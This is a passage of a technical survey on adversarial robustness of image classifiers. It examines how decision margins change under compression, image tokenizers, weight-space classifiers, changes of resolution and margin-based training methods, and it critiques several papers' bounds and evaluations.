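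They also attacked deep CIFAR-10 networks. A Fourier ℓ∞ budget of 20/255 reduced the accuracy of every published defence they tested almost to zero, so these networks have no special robustness in the Fourier ℓ∞ norm. The attack needed a budget of 50/255 instead of 8/255 to succeed against an ordinary network using only low frequencies. A smaller band allows a smaller total change, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable. But if part of the difference comes from the network, the theorem can't explain that part.

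### The same architecture with different preferences

A network's frequency preferences also depend on its training. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* found different perturbation spectra in three networks with the same architecture, ResNet-18: one trained on ordinary images, one on low-pass images and one adversarially. On CIFAR-10 test images reduced to their lowest 8 × 8 frequencies, accuracy was 17.9% for the ordinary network, 45.3% for the one trained on low-pass images and 57.8% for the adversarially trained one.

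The comparison points to training as another possible cause of the inexact mirroring. If the same training settings suit flipped images less well than ordinary ones, the margins could change. The comparison doesn't explain why different architectures use different frequencies.

The optimizer may matter more for transformers than for convolutional networks, because researchers usually train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Singh started two copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had differently rotated weights in their attention layers. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, about ten thousand times as far as two copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation.

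Singh didn't measure margins or frequencies, and the rotations were inside the network. But a vision transformer's first layer can compensate for a rotation within each patch only if the optimizer is rotation-equivariant. Because Adam is not, training with it could leave a mismatch in the margins even in a vision transformer.

### How much of the mismatch can the architecture explain?

We can split each margin in the frequency-flip experiment into a part that moved with the data and a part that didn't. Let m be the margin in some frequency window for the ordinary images, and m′ the margin in the mirrored window for the flipped images. If the mirroring is exact, m = m′. Otherwise, the part that moved with the data is √(m·m′), and the part that didn't is the factor √(m/m′), which multiplies √(m·m′) to give m and divides it to give m′.

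The published scales of the margin maps allow a rough estimate for the largest margins. For LeNet on MNIST, the scales end at 50 and 30, which gives a common part of about 39 and a deviation factor of 1.3. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the deviation factor is 1 for VGG-19, 1.3 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for DenseNet-121. These deviations reflect chance, training settings and DeepFool's errors as well as the architecture. They are small compared with the contrast between frequencies. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, about half of the test images had a full margin below 1, while the largest margins at high frequencies were in the tens.

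A modest change in distance can still change robust accuracy a lot if many images have margins close to the attack budget. Flipping the frequencies lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by 13 to 15 points, and the architecture could account for nearly all of that drop. A fully connected network trained with gradient descent and tested with equivalent attacks would show no drop beyond the variation between runs. But the attacks differed slightly and the training settings were not tuned, which may also have contributed.

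Repeating the adversarial training with a fully connected network and with a convolutional network without pooling would help separate these causes. Any drop in the fully connected network would have to come from the optimizer, the attack or chance. If the drop were large in the usual convolutional networks but disappeared without pooling, pooling would be the main reason the mirroring is inexact.

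## What happens to margins under compression, tokenization and changes of resolution?

Compression, tokenization and changes of resolution can make margins larger or smaller, and studies of them often reach different conclusions because they measure different distances. The frequency flip was a simpler case because it preserved both information and ℓ2 distances, while these transformations generally preserve neither. Only some of the studies retrain the network after applying the transformation.

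### Before or after the transformation

A transformation C maps an image x to C(x), and a classifier f then predicts f(C(x)). Interpreting a result requires knowing whether f was trained on transformed inputs, whether C discards information, and whether the attacker changes x or C(x).

| Transformation | Did f learn from transformed inputs? | Does C lose information? | Where the budget applies |
|---|---|---|---|
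| Frequency flip | Yes | No | Either side, with the same ℓ2 margin |
| JPEG or PCA, followed by an attack | No | Yes | After C |
| Image tokenizer | Mostly | Yes | Before C |
| Fitting a small network to the image | Yes | Some | Before C |
| Shrinking the image | Yes | Yes | After C |

If the attacker changes the transformed input, the margin is the size of the smallest η for which f(C(x) + η) is a different class from f(C(x)). If the attacker changes the image itself, it is the size of the smallest δ for which f(C(x + δ)) is a different class. Suppose C never increases a distance by more than a factor L. A δ that changes the class must move C(x) at least as far as f's boundary, but it can't move C(x) further than L‖δ‖. Therefore

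margin before C ≥ (margin after C) / L.

No such formula gives an upper bound on the margin before C, because C may not map any image to the nearest point on f's boundary.

The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows how much the two margins can differ. Let C set the second coordinate to zero, a small version of compression by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the leading components. Here L = 1 in ℓ2.

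| Input | ℓ2 margin without compression | Margin after C | Margin before C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 11/5 = 2.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/3 = 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2/5 = 0.4 | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6/3 = 2 |

Compression shrinks the first input's margin and enlarges the second's, whether the attacker acts before or after C. An attacker who acts after C has an advantage because they can change the second coordinate, which f still uses. Retraining f on compressed inputs by gradient descent, starting from zero weights, would leave its second weight at zero. The margins would then be 1 and 2 both before and after C, and the attacker's advantage would disappear.

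Rounding is harder to describe with a single factor L. If C rounds to whole numbers, 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1, while 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0. JPEG rounds the DCT coefficients of small blocks of the image, so it has many such jumps, with flat stretches between them.

### Does compression amplify attacks?

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue that compression brings decision boundaries closer to images. They compressed images with JPEG, PCA or a related method and then let an attacker perturb the compressed images. The networks were not trained further on compressed images, so they may have been sensitive to directions along which compression had removed the variation.

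Their main example is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 23.4% under FGSM, the one-step attack, and 8.5% when JPEG compression came first. But their own test of different budgets shows a much smaller effect for the same network:

| Accuracy (%) | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1 | 22.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| JPEG, then FGSM | 38.2 | 19.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
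| Difference | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The 8.5% should be compared with 10.0%, not with 23.4%, which is closest to the result for a smaller budget. The main results table lists 10.0% and 8.5% under a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.06, so at least one of the labels is wrong. In both tables, however, the difference at equal budgets is 1.6 points, not 15. The paper also states that the difference grows with the budget, but in percentage points it shrinks.

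Budgets may also differ in the ImageNet experiments. Evans and colleagues state that they used identical budgets throughout, but their listed defaults give FGSM a budget of 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.02 after JPEG. PGD gets 2/255 (about 0.008) and 5 steps on ordinary images, but 0.02 and 10 steps after JPEG. The ImageNet table doesn't list its budgets. In that table, PGD reduced a ResNet-50 to 9.7% accuracy without compression and to 1.0% after JPEG. The typical change per colour value, calculated from the reported image quality, was about 0.012 without compression and 0.030 after JPEG, although the JPEG figure may include the error from compression itself.

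Compression also causes errors without any attack, as these ImageNet accuracies show:

| Network | Original images | JPEG | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 66.3% | 54.1% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 80.0% | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| ViT-L/16, a larger one | 78.8% | 68.7% | 67.3% |

The default compression was stronger in these tests than in the attacks (JPEG quality 25 instead of 55), so compression probably reduced accuracy less on the attacked images. Still, a loss of a few points would be enough to explain the differences on CIFAR-100 at equal budgets. Comparing only images that the network still classifies correctly after compression would separate the two effects.

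The best evidence for amplification comes from tests of six published defences on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. When the images were compressed first, accuracy fell by a further 7 to 9 points under FGSM and 4 to 8 points under PGD. Here too, the accuracy on compressed but unattacked images is missing.

### Decision space reduction

The proposed explanation is "decision space reduction", a shrinking of the region around an image that the network assigns to the correct class. Evans and colleagues tested for it on 100 correctly classified images. They moved each image within a plane containing the gradient of the loss and a random direction, up to 0.35 along each, and classified 61 × 61 points with and without JPEG. As compression got stronger, the network classified fewer points correctly, and the average logit gap in favour of the correct class fell.

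However, the researchers compressed the images after moving them, whereas the attacks were applied after compression. The measurement therefore describes the margin before compression, but the attacks depend on the margin after it. Some of the decline must also come from images that the classifier mislabels because of JPEG compression alone, since the researchers selected the images before compressing them.

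The order made a large difference in their experiments. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, applying JPEG after an FGSM attack raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%. They suggest that compression shrinks the correctly classified region around a clean image but can bring an attacked image back into it. A simpler explanation is that the attacker computed the perturbation for f without accounting for C, so JPEG removed part of it.

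An attacker who takes the compression into account can be more effective. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested compression-based defences with attacks adapted to them and concluded that compression alone is not a sufficient defence. Defences that reconstruct realistic-looking images resisted these attacks better. One defence suffered from gradient masking.

### A bound in the wrong direction

The theoretical argument for decision space reduction contains an error that affects its conclusion. Proposition 1 in the paper by Evans and colleagues states that the margin r of the whole system at x satisfies

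r ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f · L_C),

where m is the logit gap in favour of the correct class, and L_f and L_C are the Lipschitz constants of f and C. The proof starts from the correct observation that a change δ alters the logits by at most L_f · L_C · ‖δ‖. It then assumes that the change reaches the boundary as soon as this maximum exceeds m. But the actual alteration may be far below the maximum. All that follows is that a change too small to close the gap even at the maximum rate is safe. This gives a lower bound, with the factor √2 that appeared earlier for the difference between two logits:

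r ≥ m(C(x)) / (√2 · L_f · L_C).

The linear example contradicts the published upper bound. For the input (1, 2), the compressed score is 3, L_f is 5 and L_C is 1, so the proposition would limit the margin before C to 0.6, but the true margin is 1.

If compression reduces m, the guaranteed margin falls, but the actual margin may stay the same or rise. The proposition also requires C to have a finite Lipschitz constant L_C around x, and JPEG has none at its jumps. In the flat regions between jumps, L_C is zero and the formula gives no useful limit.

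### Networks trained on compressed images

Results for networks trained on compressed images don't show a general shrinking of margins. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a paper on adversarial examples, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with and without JPEG at four image sizes. In the JPEG version, the system compresses each image after the perturbation is added. They recorded how large a perturbation had to be to make a network misclassify 90% of the test images it had originally classified correctly.

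For photographs of 30 kinds of food, the required ℓ2 length with JPEG was between 0.66 and 1.37 times the length without it. JPEG increased the length at every size for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and decreased it at every size for a classifier built on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions. A second task was to identify which of ten image generators had produced a picture. In that task, JPEG increased the required length in all 16 comparisons, by a factor of up to about 8.

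Some of these increases could come from attacks that failed to follow gradients through JPEG's rounding. The decreases for CLIP are harder to explain that way. Whether JPEG enlarges or shrinks the measured margin depends on the network and the task.

### Image tokenizers

A discrete image tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes that other models can process like words. An encoder network computes a list of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. A perturbation too small to change any of the nearest entries does not affect the models that read the codes, so tokenizers might offer some protection.

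Discrete image tokenizers gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks in tests by Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. The attacks changed the pixels before tokenization. The codebook step has no useful gradient, so the attacks treated that step as if it left the vectors unchanged. Classifiers built on the tokenizer UniTok were correct on 84.1% of unaltered images, averaged over three datasets, and on none when attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

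The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder so that its vectors for a perturbed image nearly match the original encoder's vectors for the unperturbed image. This fine-tuning needs no labels and doesn't change the codebook or any later component. In the notation above, it makes C less sensitive and leaves f the same.

| UniTok encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
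| Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a budget of 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned with 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned with 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuned with 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

The accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, which targets the complete classifier and differs from the attack used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with perturbations of 8/255 raised the accuracy of FuseLIP, a model that uses another tokenizer, from 4.0% to 55.2% under attacks of 2/255, averaged over two classification and two retrieval tasks. Its accuracy without an attack fell from 77.3% to 72.2%. These gains required no change to f, so a large part of the vulnerability lay in the encoder.

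The number of changed codes is a poor measure of the damage. With the original tokenizers, even unsuccessful label-free attacks at 4/255 changed about 125 of an image's 128 codes. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) separated the number of changed codes from the distance the vectors move by designing two attacks. One stops pushing a vector once its code has changed, and the other keeps pushing. Both changed about 99% of the codes on the medical tokenizer MedITok.

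The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. A classifier that read the codes had an AUC of 0.919 without an attack, 0.868 after the attack that stops and 0.239 after the one that continues. The second attack moved the vectors about twice as far. In a medical vision-language model that uses MedITok, 98% of the answers survived the first attack at a larger budget, and 1% survived the second. Evidently f can give nearly the same output for neighbouring codes, so crossing a boundary of the codebook does not always mean crossing a decision boundary.

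A tokenizer has no single margin, because the distance to the decision boundary depends on what comes after the tokenizer (f) as well as on C. Loughzali and colleagues attacked systems that turn the codes back into an image and classify it. An attack with access to the labels reduced the AUC of these systems to at most 0.013 for all four tokenizers tested, but left classifiers that read the codes directly at 0.74 to 0.78. For MedITok, the label-free attack that keeps pushing had the opposite effect, with an AUC of 0.923 for the reconstructed image and 0.239 for the codes. The budgets were 2/255 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, which is 1/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale.

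Without a tokenizer, the image classifiers' AUC under attack was 0.00 at every budget. Adding one therefore gave them almost no protection at 2/255, although a test at that budget would not detect a small increase in margins, because the attack defeats the classifiers with or without a tokenizer.

Fine-tuning the encoder was also less successful in the medical study. It helped against the type of attack used in training, but when the attack targeted the image classifier, the AUC fell to about zero for the tokenizers with learned codebooks. This doesn't contradict the gains for UniTok and FuseLIP, because Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned with a different loss and on only 128 images, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set.

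### Classifiers that read a network's weights

The weights of a small neural network can also represent an image. This network, called an implicit neural representation, takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness. Here C is a training process that fits the network to the image, and f classifies the image from the fitted weights. To save space, all images can share most of the weights, so that only a short list of numbers, 512 for an MNIST digit, differs from image to image.

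Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, reported that these systems resist standard attacks without adversarial training. The researchers applied the budget to the image, partly because it is hard to tell how much a given change in the weights would alter what a person sees. The table gives accuracies in per cent for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing.

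| Attack | MNIST, ε = 4/256 | MNIST, ε = 32/256 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 97.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| PGD through the whole fitting process | 94.9 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 |
| PGD through the fitting in short segments | 93.9 | 69.8 | 79.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoAttack | 96.8 | 44.0 | 80.8 | 5.0 |
| Gradient attack that bypasses the fitting | 9.5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

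Shor and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent robustness. The first is that fitting "scrubs" the image. Small networks of this kind learn broad patterns first, so a few fitting steps may leave out a fine-grained perturbation. The second is gradient masking, since an attacker has to compute gradients through all the fitting steps and those gradients become too weak to be useful.

The last row of the table supports gradient masking. The attack in that row approximates the gradient crudely, by treating the fitting process as if it changed nothing. This approximation only guides the search for a perturbation, so any perturbed image that the complete system misclassifies is still a valid adversarial example. At most 9.5% of the MNIST test images can therefore be both correctly classified and more than 4/256 from the boundary, compared with the 93.9% or more estimated from the other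 attacks. If fitting removed all perturbations of this size, better gradients would not have helped an attack find these examples.

The size of the drop is still surprising. AutoAttack left MNIST accuracy at 96.8% for the same budget, even though it includes a method that needs no gradients and that masking therefore shouldn't affect. Accuracy under the bypassing attack also hardly changes between budgets of 4/256 and 32/256. Tests at budgets well below 4/256 would show how large the margins are, since accuracy has to return to 97.6% as the budget approaches zero.

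Attacking these systems is slow. In one measurement, classifying an MNIST digit took 1.5 seconds and attacking it took 150 seconds. The delay may deter some attackers, but it doesn't move the boundary further from the image.

### Higher resolution

Experiments with image resolution show that the choice of norm can reverse a conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks at each size. With three datasets and 16 combinations of network and defence, they trained 192 networks. To find small perturbations, they followed the gradient of the loss until the prediction changed. The sizes of these perturbations are upper bounds on the margins, as with other attacks.

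They measured a perturbation by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value. For each network, they reported the MSE needed to fool 90% of the correctly classified images. This is the 90th percentile of those images' margins, so the typical image needs less. On VegSeed, a collection of vegetable seed photographs, this MSE fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 for the most robust network. They concluded that higher-resolution images are easier to attack.

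A perturbation of an image with n colour values has an ℓ2 length of √(n · MSE). A colour image has 12,288 values at 64 × 64 pixels and 480,000 at 400 × 400, about 39 times as many, so the ℓ2 length increases unless the MSE falls by at least that factor. On VegSeed the MSE fell by a factor of only 15, and the ℓ2 length rose by a factor of 1.6, from 2.86 to 4.55.

That comparison also changes the network. The most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at 400, both adversarially trained. The following table keeps the network and defence the same and gives MSE in millionths.

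| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | ℓ2 at 64 | ℓ2 at 400 | Change in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, adversarially trained EfficientNet | 667 | 21.9 | 2.86 | 3.24 | × 1.1 |
| VegSeed, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 242 | 43.2 | 1.72 | 4.55 | × 2.6 |
| Food photographs, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 | × 2.6 |
| Image generators, ordinary EfficientNet | 6.36 | 0.758 | 0.28 | 0.60 | × 2.2 |
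| Image generators, adversarially trained MobileNet | 71.1 | 0.208 | 0.93 | 0.32 | × 0.34 |

For the food photographs, the ℓ2 length rose for all 16 combinations. In the image-generator task, it fell for seven of the 16, all MobileNets or ResNet-50s. These networks became easier to attack by either measure. The task may depend on faint traces in fine detail, which would give an attacker more to exploit at high resolution.

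One way to decide whether MSE or ℓ2 is the better measure here is to consider a classifier that shrinks a large image by averaging blocks of b × b pixels, then applies a low-resolution network. The smallest change that shifts a block's average by a given amount shifts every pixel in the block by that amount. The MSE needed to fool this classifier is therefore the same as for the low-resolution network, while the ℓ2 length is b times as large. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side would multiply the ℓ2 length by 6.25 without making the classifier any better at recognising images.

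Against that baseline, the high-resolution networks did lose robustness, because their ℓ2 lengths grew by much less than a factor of 6.25 or even fell. It is therefore reasonable for Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues to use a constant MSE as the reference point. But their results don't show that boundaries generally move closer to images in ℓ2, the norm they use in their definitions.

The results for CLIP suggest that the number of inputs to the network isn't the whole explanation. CLIP always receives 224 × 224 pixels, so smaller images are enlarged and bigger ones shrunk. For the food photographs, the required MSE still fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels. An attacker who perturbs a 64-pixel image can reach only about 8% of the dimensions of CLIP's input, because enlarging the image produces smooth patterns. If those dimensions were a random subspace, the margin there would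 be about 3.5 times the full margin, and the MSE about 12 times as large. The estimate is rough, because the subspace isn't random and the enlarged photographs also contain less detail, but it shows that restricting the attacker to a subspace can produce part of the apparent robustness at low resolution.

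## How does training change the margins?

Training can enlarge margins considerably, but a larger measured margin doesn't reliably bring higher robust accuracy under strong attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, and so do the best of the methods that enlarge margins directly. Other methods mainly raise the estimated margin, and their apparent robustness disappears when researchers test it with several different attacks.

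### A small shift in the training points

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used their synthetic dataset with two informative directions to test how much the boundary depends on the exact positions of the training points. Each of the dataset's 10,000 points has 100 coordinates, of which 98 are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data are randomly rotated, as in the dataset with one informative direction.

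The small feature is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, where ε is the size of the feature, not an attack budget. One flat cut separates the classes for any positive ε. The alternating feature is ρk for one class and ρ(k + ½) for the other, where k is a random whole number from −3 to 2. With ρ = 20, one class is at −60, −40, …, 40 and the other at −50, −30, …, 50, so separating them perfectly with this feature takes eleven cuts.

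The researchers trained their network with 10 hidden layers on versions of this dataset that differed only in ε. When ε was below about 0.2, the network almost ignored the small feature and separated the classes with the alternating one. Above 0.5, it suddenly relied on the small feature alone, with a single flat boundary. It classified all test points correctly in both cases, and changing the random seed made no difference. The data did not require this switch, since the eleven cuts along the alternating feature work equally well for every ε.

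Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each training point by only 0.3, while the noise alone puts two random points about 14 apart. Yet the network learns a completely different boundary. The old boundary cuts midway between the alternating values, 5 away from the nearest points, while the new flat cut is only ε away, or little more than 0.5 just after the switch. Ordinary training evidently doesn't maximise the input margin, even when the same network can learn a boundary about ten times as far away.

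Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that keep each class's training points in one connected region, joined by straight paths if possible. When ε is tiny, a straight path between two points of the same class runs very close to points of the other class, so such a boundary is hard to find. They leave open whether another bias could cause the switch. Scale is one candidate, because gradient descent tends to learn faster from coordinates with larger values, and raising ε enlarges the small feature. The experiment shows that the boundary is sensitive to the positions of the training points, but not why.

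### Low-frequency perturbations and high-frequency margins

Adversarial training also moves the training points slightly. In the adversarially trained networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured, margins were much larger than in ordinary networks on all three datasets, and they grew most at high frequencies. (On flipped images, the largest margins were at low frequencies instead.)

On ImageNet, the ordinary network's high-frequency margins were already far larger than the ℓ2 training budget of 3, so the training attacks could not have reached the boundary in those directions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training turned a nearly even margin curve into a steep one, which suggests that the network had stopped using high-frequency features it would otherwise have relied on. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, from 76.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50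 to 57.9% for the adversarially trained one.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the energy of the training perturbations was concentrated at low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this to their synthetic dataset, where a small shift along one direction changed the margin along another. In their view, adversarial training uses the same sensitivity to hide some features from the network.

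A simpler explanation may be that the attack puts little energy into high frequencies because the network hardly responds to them. By the earlier formula for linear classifiers, if the full margin is 1 and the high-frequency margin is 20, high frequencies get only 1/400 of the perturbation's energy. If the network began to rely on high frequencies again, the attack would shift there and the loss would rise, so even a tiny high-frequency component can keep the network from using those features.

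The researchers told a NeurIPS reviewer that training only on low-frequency perturbations did not give satisfactory robustness, so the small high-frequency part seems to be necessary. This favours the explanation above, because a network trained only on low-frequency perturbations could still use fragile high-frequency features. But the researchers gave no figures, and poor robustness could have more than one cause. Measuring the margins by frequency after such training would show whether low-frequency perturbations alone can enlarge the high-frequency margins.

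### Moving a hundred images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested how many training images have to move. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, picked 100 of its 50,000 training images at random, and used DeepFool to move each one just across the boundary. They then continued training with the moved images in place of the originals, keeping the same labels.

Test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much further away from the 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It moved much less for 1,000 unmodified training images.

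So a few images can reshape the boundary, but mostly near those images. This is some reason to think that adversarial training has to perturb most of the training set to make a network robust in general. The experiment doesn't show that the 100 images became robust, because the large increase in margin was along the old perturbation and an attacker can choose a new one.

### Large-margin losses

Adversarial training applies the same budget to every image, however close the image is to the boundary. Other methods put the margin itself into the loss. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate the distance to the boundary between the correct class y and a rival class j by

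d = (f_y − f_j) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖\*,

where f_y and f_j are the two logits at the training image. This is the distance that DeepFool computes in its first step, except that it is negative if the rival is ahead. The loss for each rival is

max(0, γ − d),

and the method takes either the sum or the largest value over the rivals. It treats all estimated margins below the target γ alike and ignores those above it. An image at 0.1γ gets the same push as one at 0.9γ, so the loss reduces the total shortfall without favouring the most vulnerable images.

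The exact gradient of this loss involves second derivatives, which need a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant during each training step and recompute it at the next. On MNIST, they found that this approximation made little difference to accuracy. But with the denominator fixed, larger logits count as a larger margin even if the boundary stays where it was. The entropy penalty of Cubuk and colleagues had the same loophole.

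### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, search for the boundary instead of estimating its distance from the gradient at the image. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training aims to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − margin(x)) + β Σ (ordinary loss at x),

where the first sum runs over correctly classified images and the second over misclassified ones. It enlarges each margin until it reaches d_max.

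To find the nearest boundary point, MMA runs PGD and then searches the line between the image and PGD's result for the point where the prediction changes. Ding and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point enlarges the margin. Multiplying the logits doesn't help, because tied logits remain tied. In practice, MMA minimises the cross-entropy loss at these boundary points and adds the ordinary loss on unaltered images to keep the attack effective during training.

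By the same analysis, adversarial training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger, in which case the margin itself may shrink. For example, suppose the rival's logit exceeds the correct one by t − 0.5 at distance t along the most harmful direction. The margin is 0.5, and the excess at a budget of 1 is also 0.5. If a training step changes the excess to 0.6t − 0.2, the excess at the budget falls from 0.5 to 0.4, as intended, but the margin also falls, from 0.5 to 0.33.

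An experiment with a large budget supports this account. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 left the network with a clean accuracy of 10.9%, about chance. When the budget instead grew from zero over 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, while others had grown beyond the budget. After MMA training with a d_max of 3, only 20.4% were below 0.05. They define the margin of a misclassified image as zero, so both figures include images that were misclassified without any perturbation. The comparison also uses a large budget, at which the theory predicts adversarial training will do badly.

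### Giving priority to the smallest margins

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how individual margins change during training. They derived a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from an image:

speed = (rate at which training raises the gap at the nearest boundary point) / (dual norm of the gap's gradient there).

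The gap is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is zero at the boundary point, so if training raises the gap there, the point ends up on the correct side of the boundary and the margin grows.

They applied the formula to one step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using FAB to find the boundary points for a batch of images. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in a network that had so far had only ordinary training, and to 29.4% in a partly robust one. The step had used these same images, so increasing some margins evidently reduced others. Each figure comes from a single batch and doesn't show how many images lose margin over a whole training run.

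Their remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds to the ordinary loss a constant λ times the average of

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise,

where R is the margin of a correctly classified image. A change in a margin R affects this cost in proportion to exp(−αR), so smaller margins count for more. To save computation, DyART replaces the largest rival logit with a smooth approximation that combines all the rivals. This puts the approximate boundary slightly closer to the image than the real one. For images within 4/255 of the boundary in the ordinary network, DyART reduced the share that lost margin in one step from 29.2% to 15.3%.

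Robust accuracy at several budgets shows how each method changes the whole distribution of margins. The table is calculated from Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets. All the networks have the same WideResNet architecture. TRADES is a version of adversarial training with a separate penalty for predictions that change under attack. GAIRAT gives more weight to images whose predicted class changes after few attack steps.

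| Training method | Misclassified | Margin up to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 | 8/255 to 16/255 | Above 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 32.7% | 21.6% |
| GAIRAT | 13.4% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% |
| MMA | 16.8% | 18.8% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 14.5% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| DyART without priority (α = 0) | 14.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 33.2% | 21.6% |

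DyART's largest gain over adversarial training was among images already far from the boundary. It raised the share of margins above 16/255 by 4.7 percentage points but reduced the share up to 4/255 by only 0.6. A likely reason is that DyART kept enlarging margins up to 16/255, while adversarial training used perturbations of at most 8/255.

Prioritizing small margins contributed little. With the published setting of α = 3, an image on the boundary counts about 1.2 times as much as one 16/255 away. Removing the priority changed robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.7% to 54.8%, within the variation between runs. A stronger priority (α = 8) raised accuracy at 4/255 from 71.7% to 72.3% and lowered it at 8/255 to 53.9%. Raising α mostly trades robustness at large budgets for robustness at small ones.

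DyART's overall advantage is also modest. At 8/255, it beat adversarial training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4. Adding generated training images raised its result to 63.9%, so more data helped far more than changing the objective.

### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Many published gains in robustness shrank or disappeared under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Of 49 networks from published defences, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, citing inflated estimates caused by gradient masking.

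Methods that enlarge margins were among those whose reported robustness fell under AutoAttack. In Ding and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, their MMA network had 47.2% robust accuracy and their adversarially trained network had 46.5%. AutoAttack lowered the MMA figure to 41.4%. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell less, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Xu and colleagues also found MMA less robust than adversarial training at all five budgets they tested. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.0% for MMA and 53.2% for adversarial training.

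MMA did better in other settings. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points, to 66.1%. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Enlarging margins can therefore work, but its success depends on the data and the norm.

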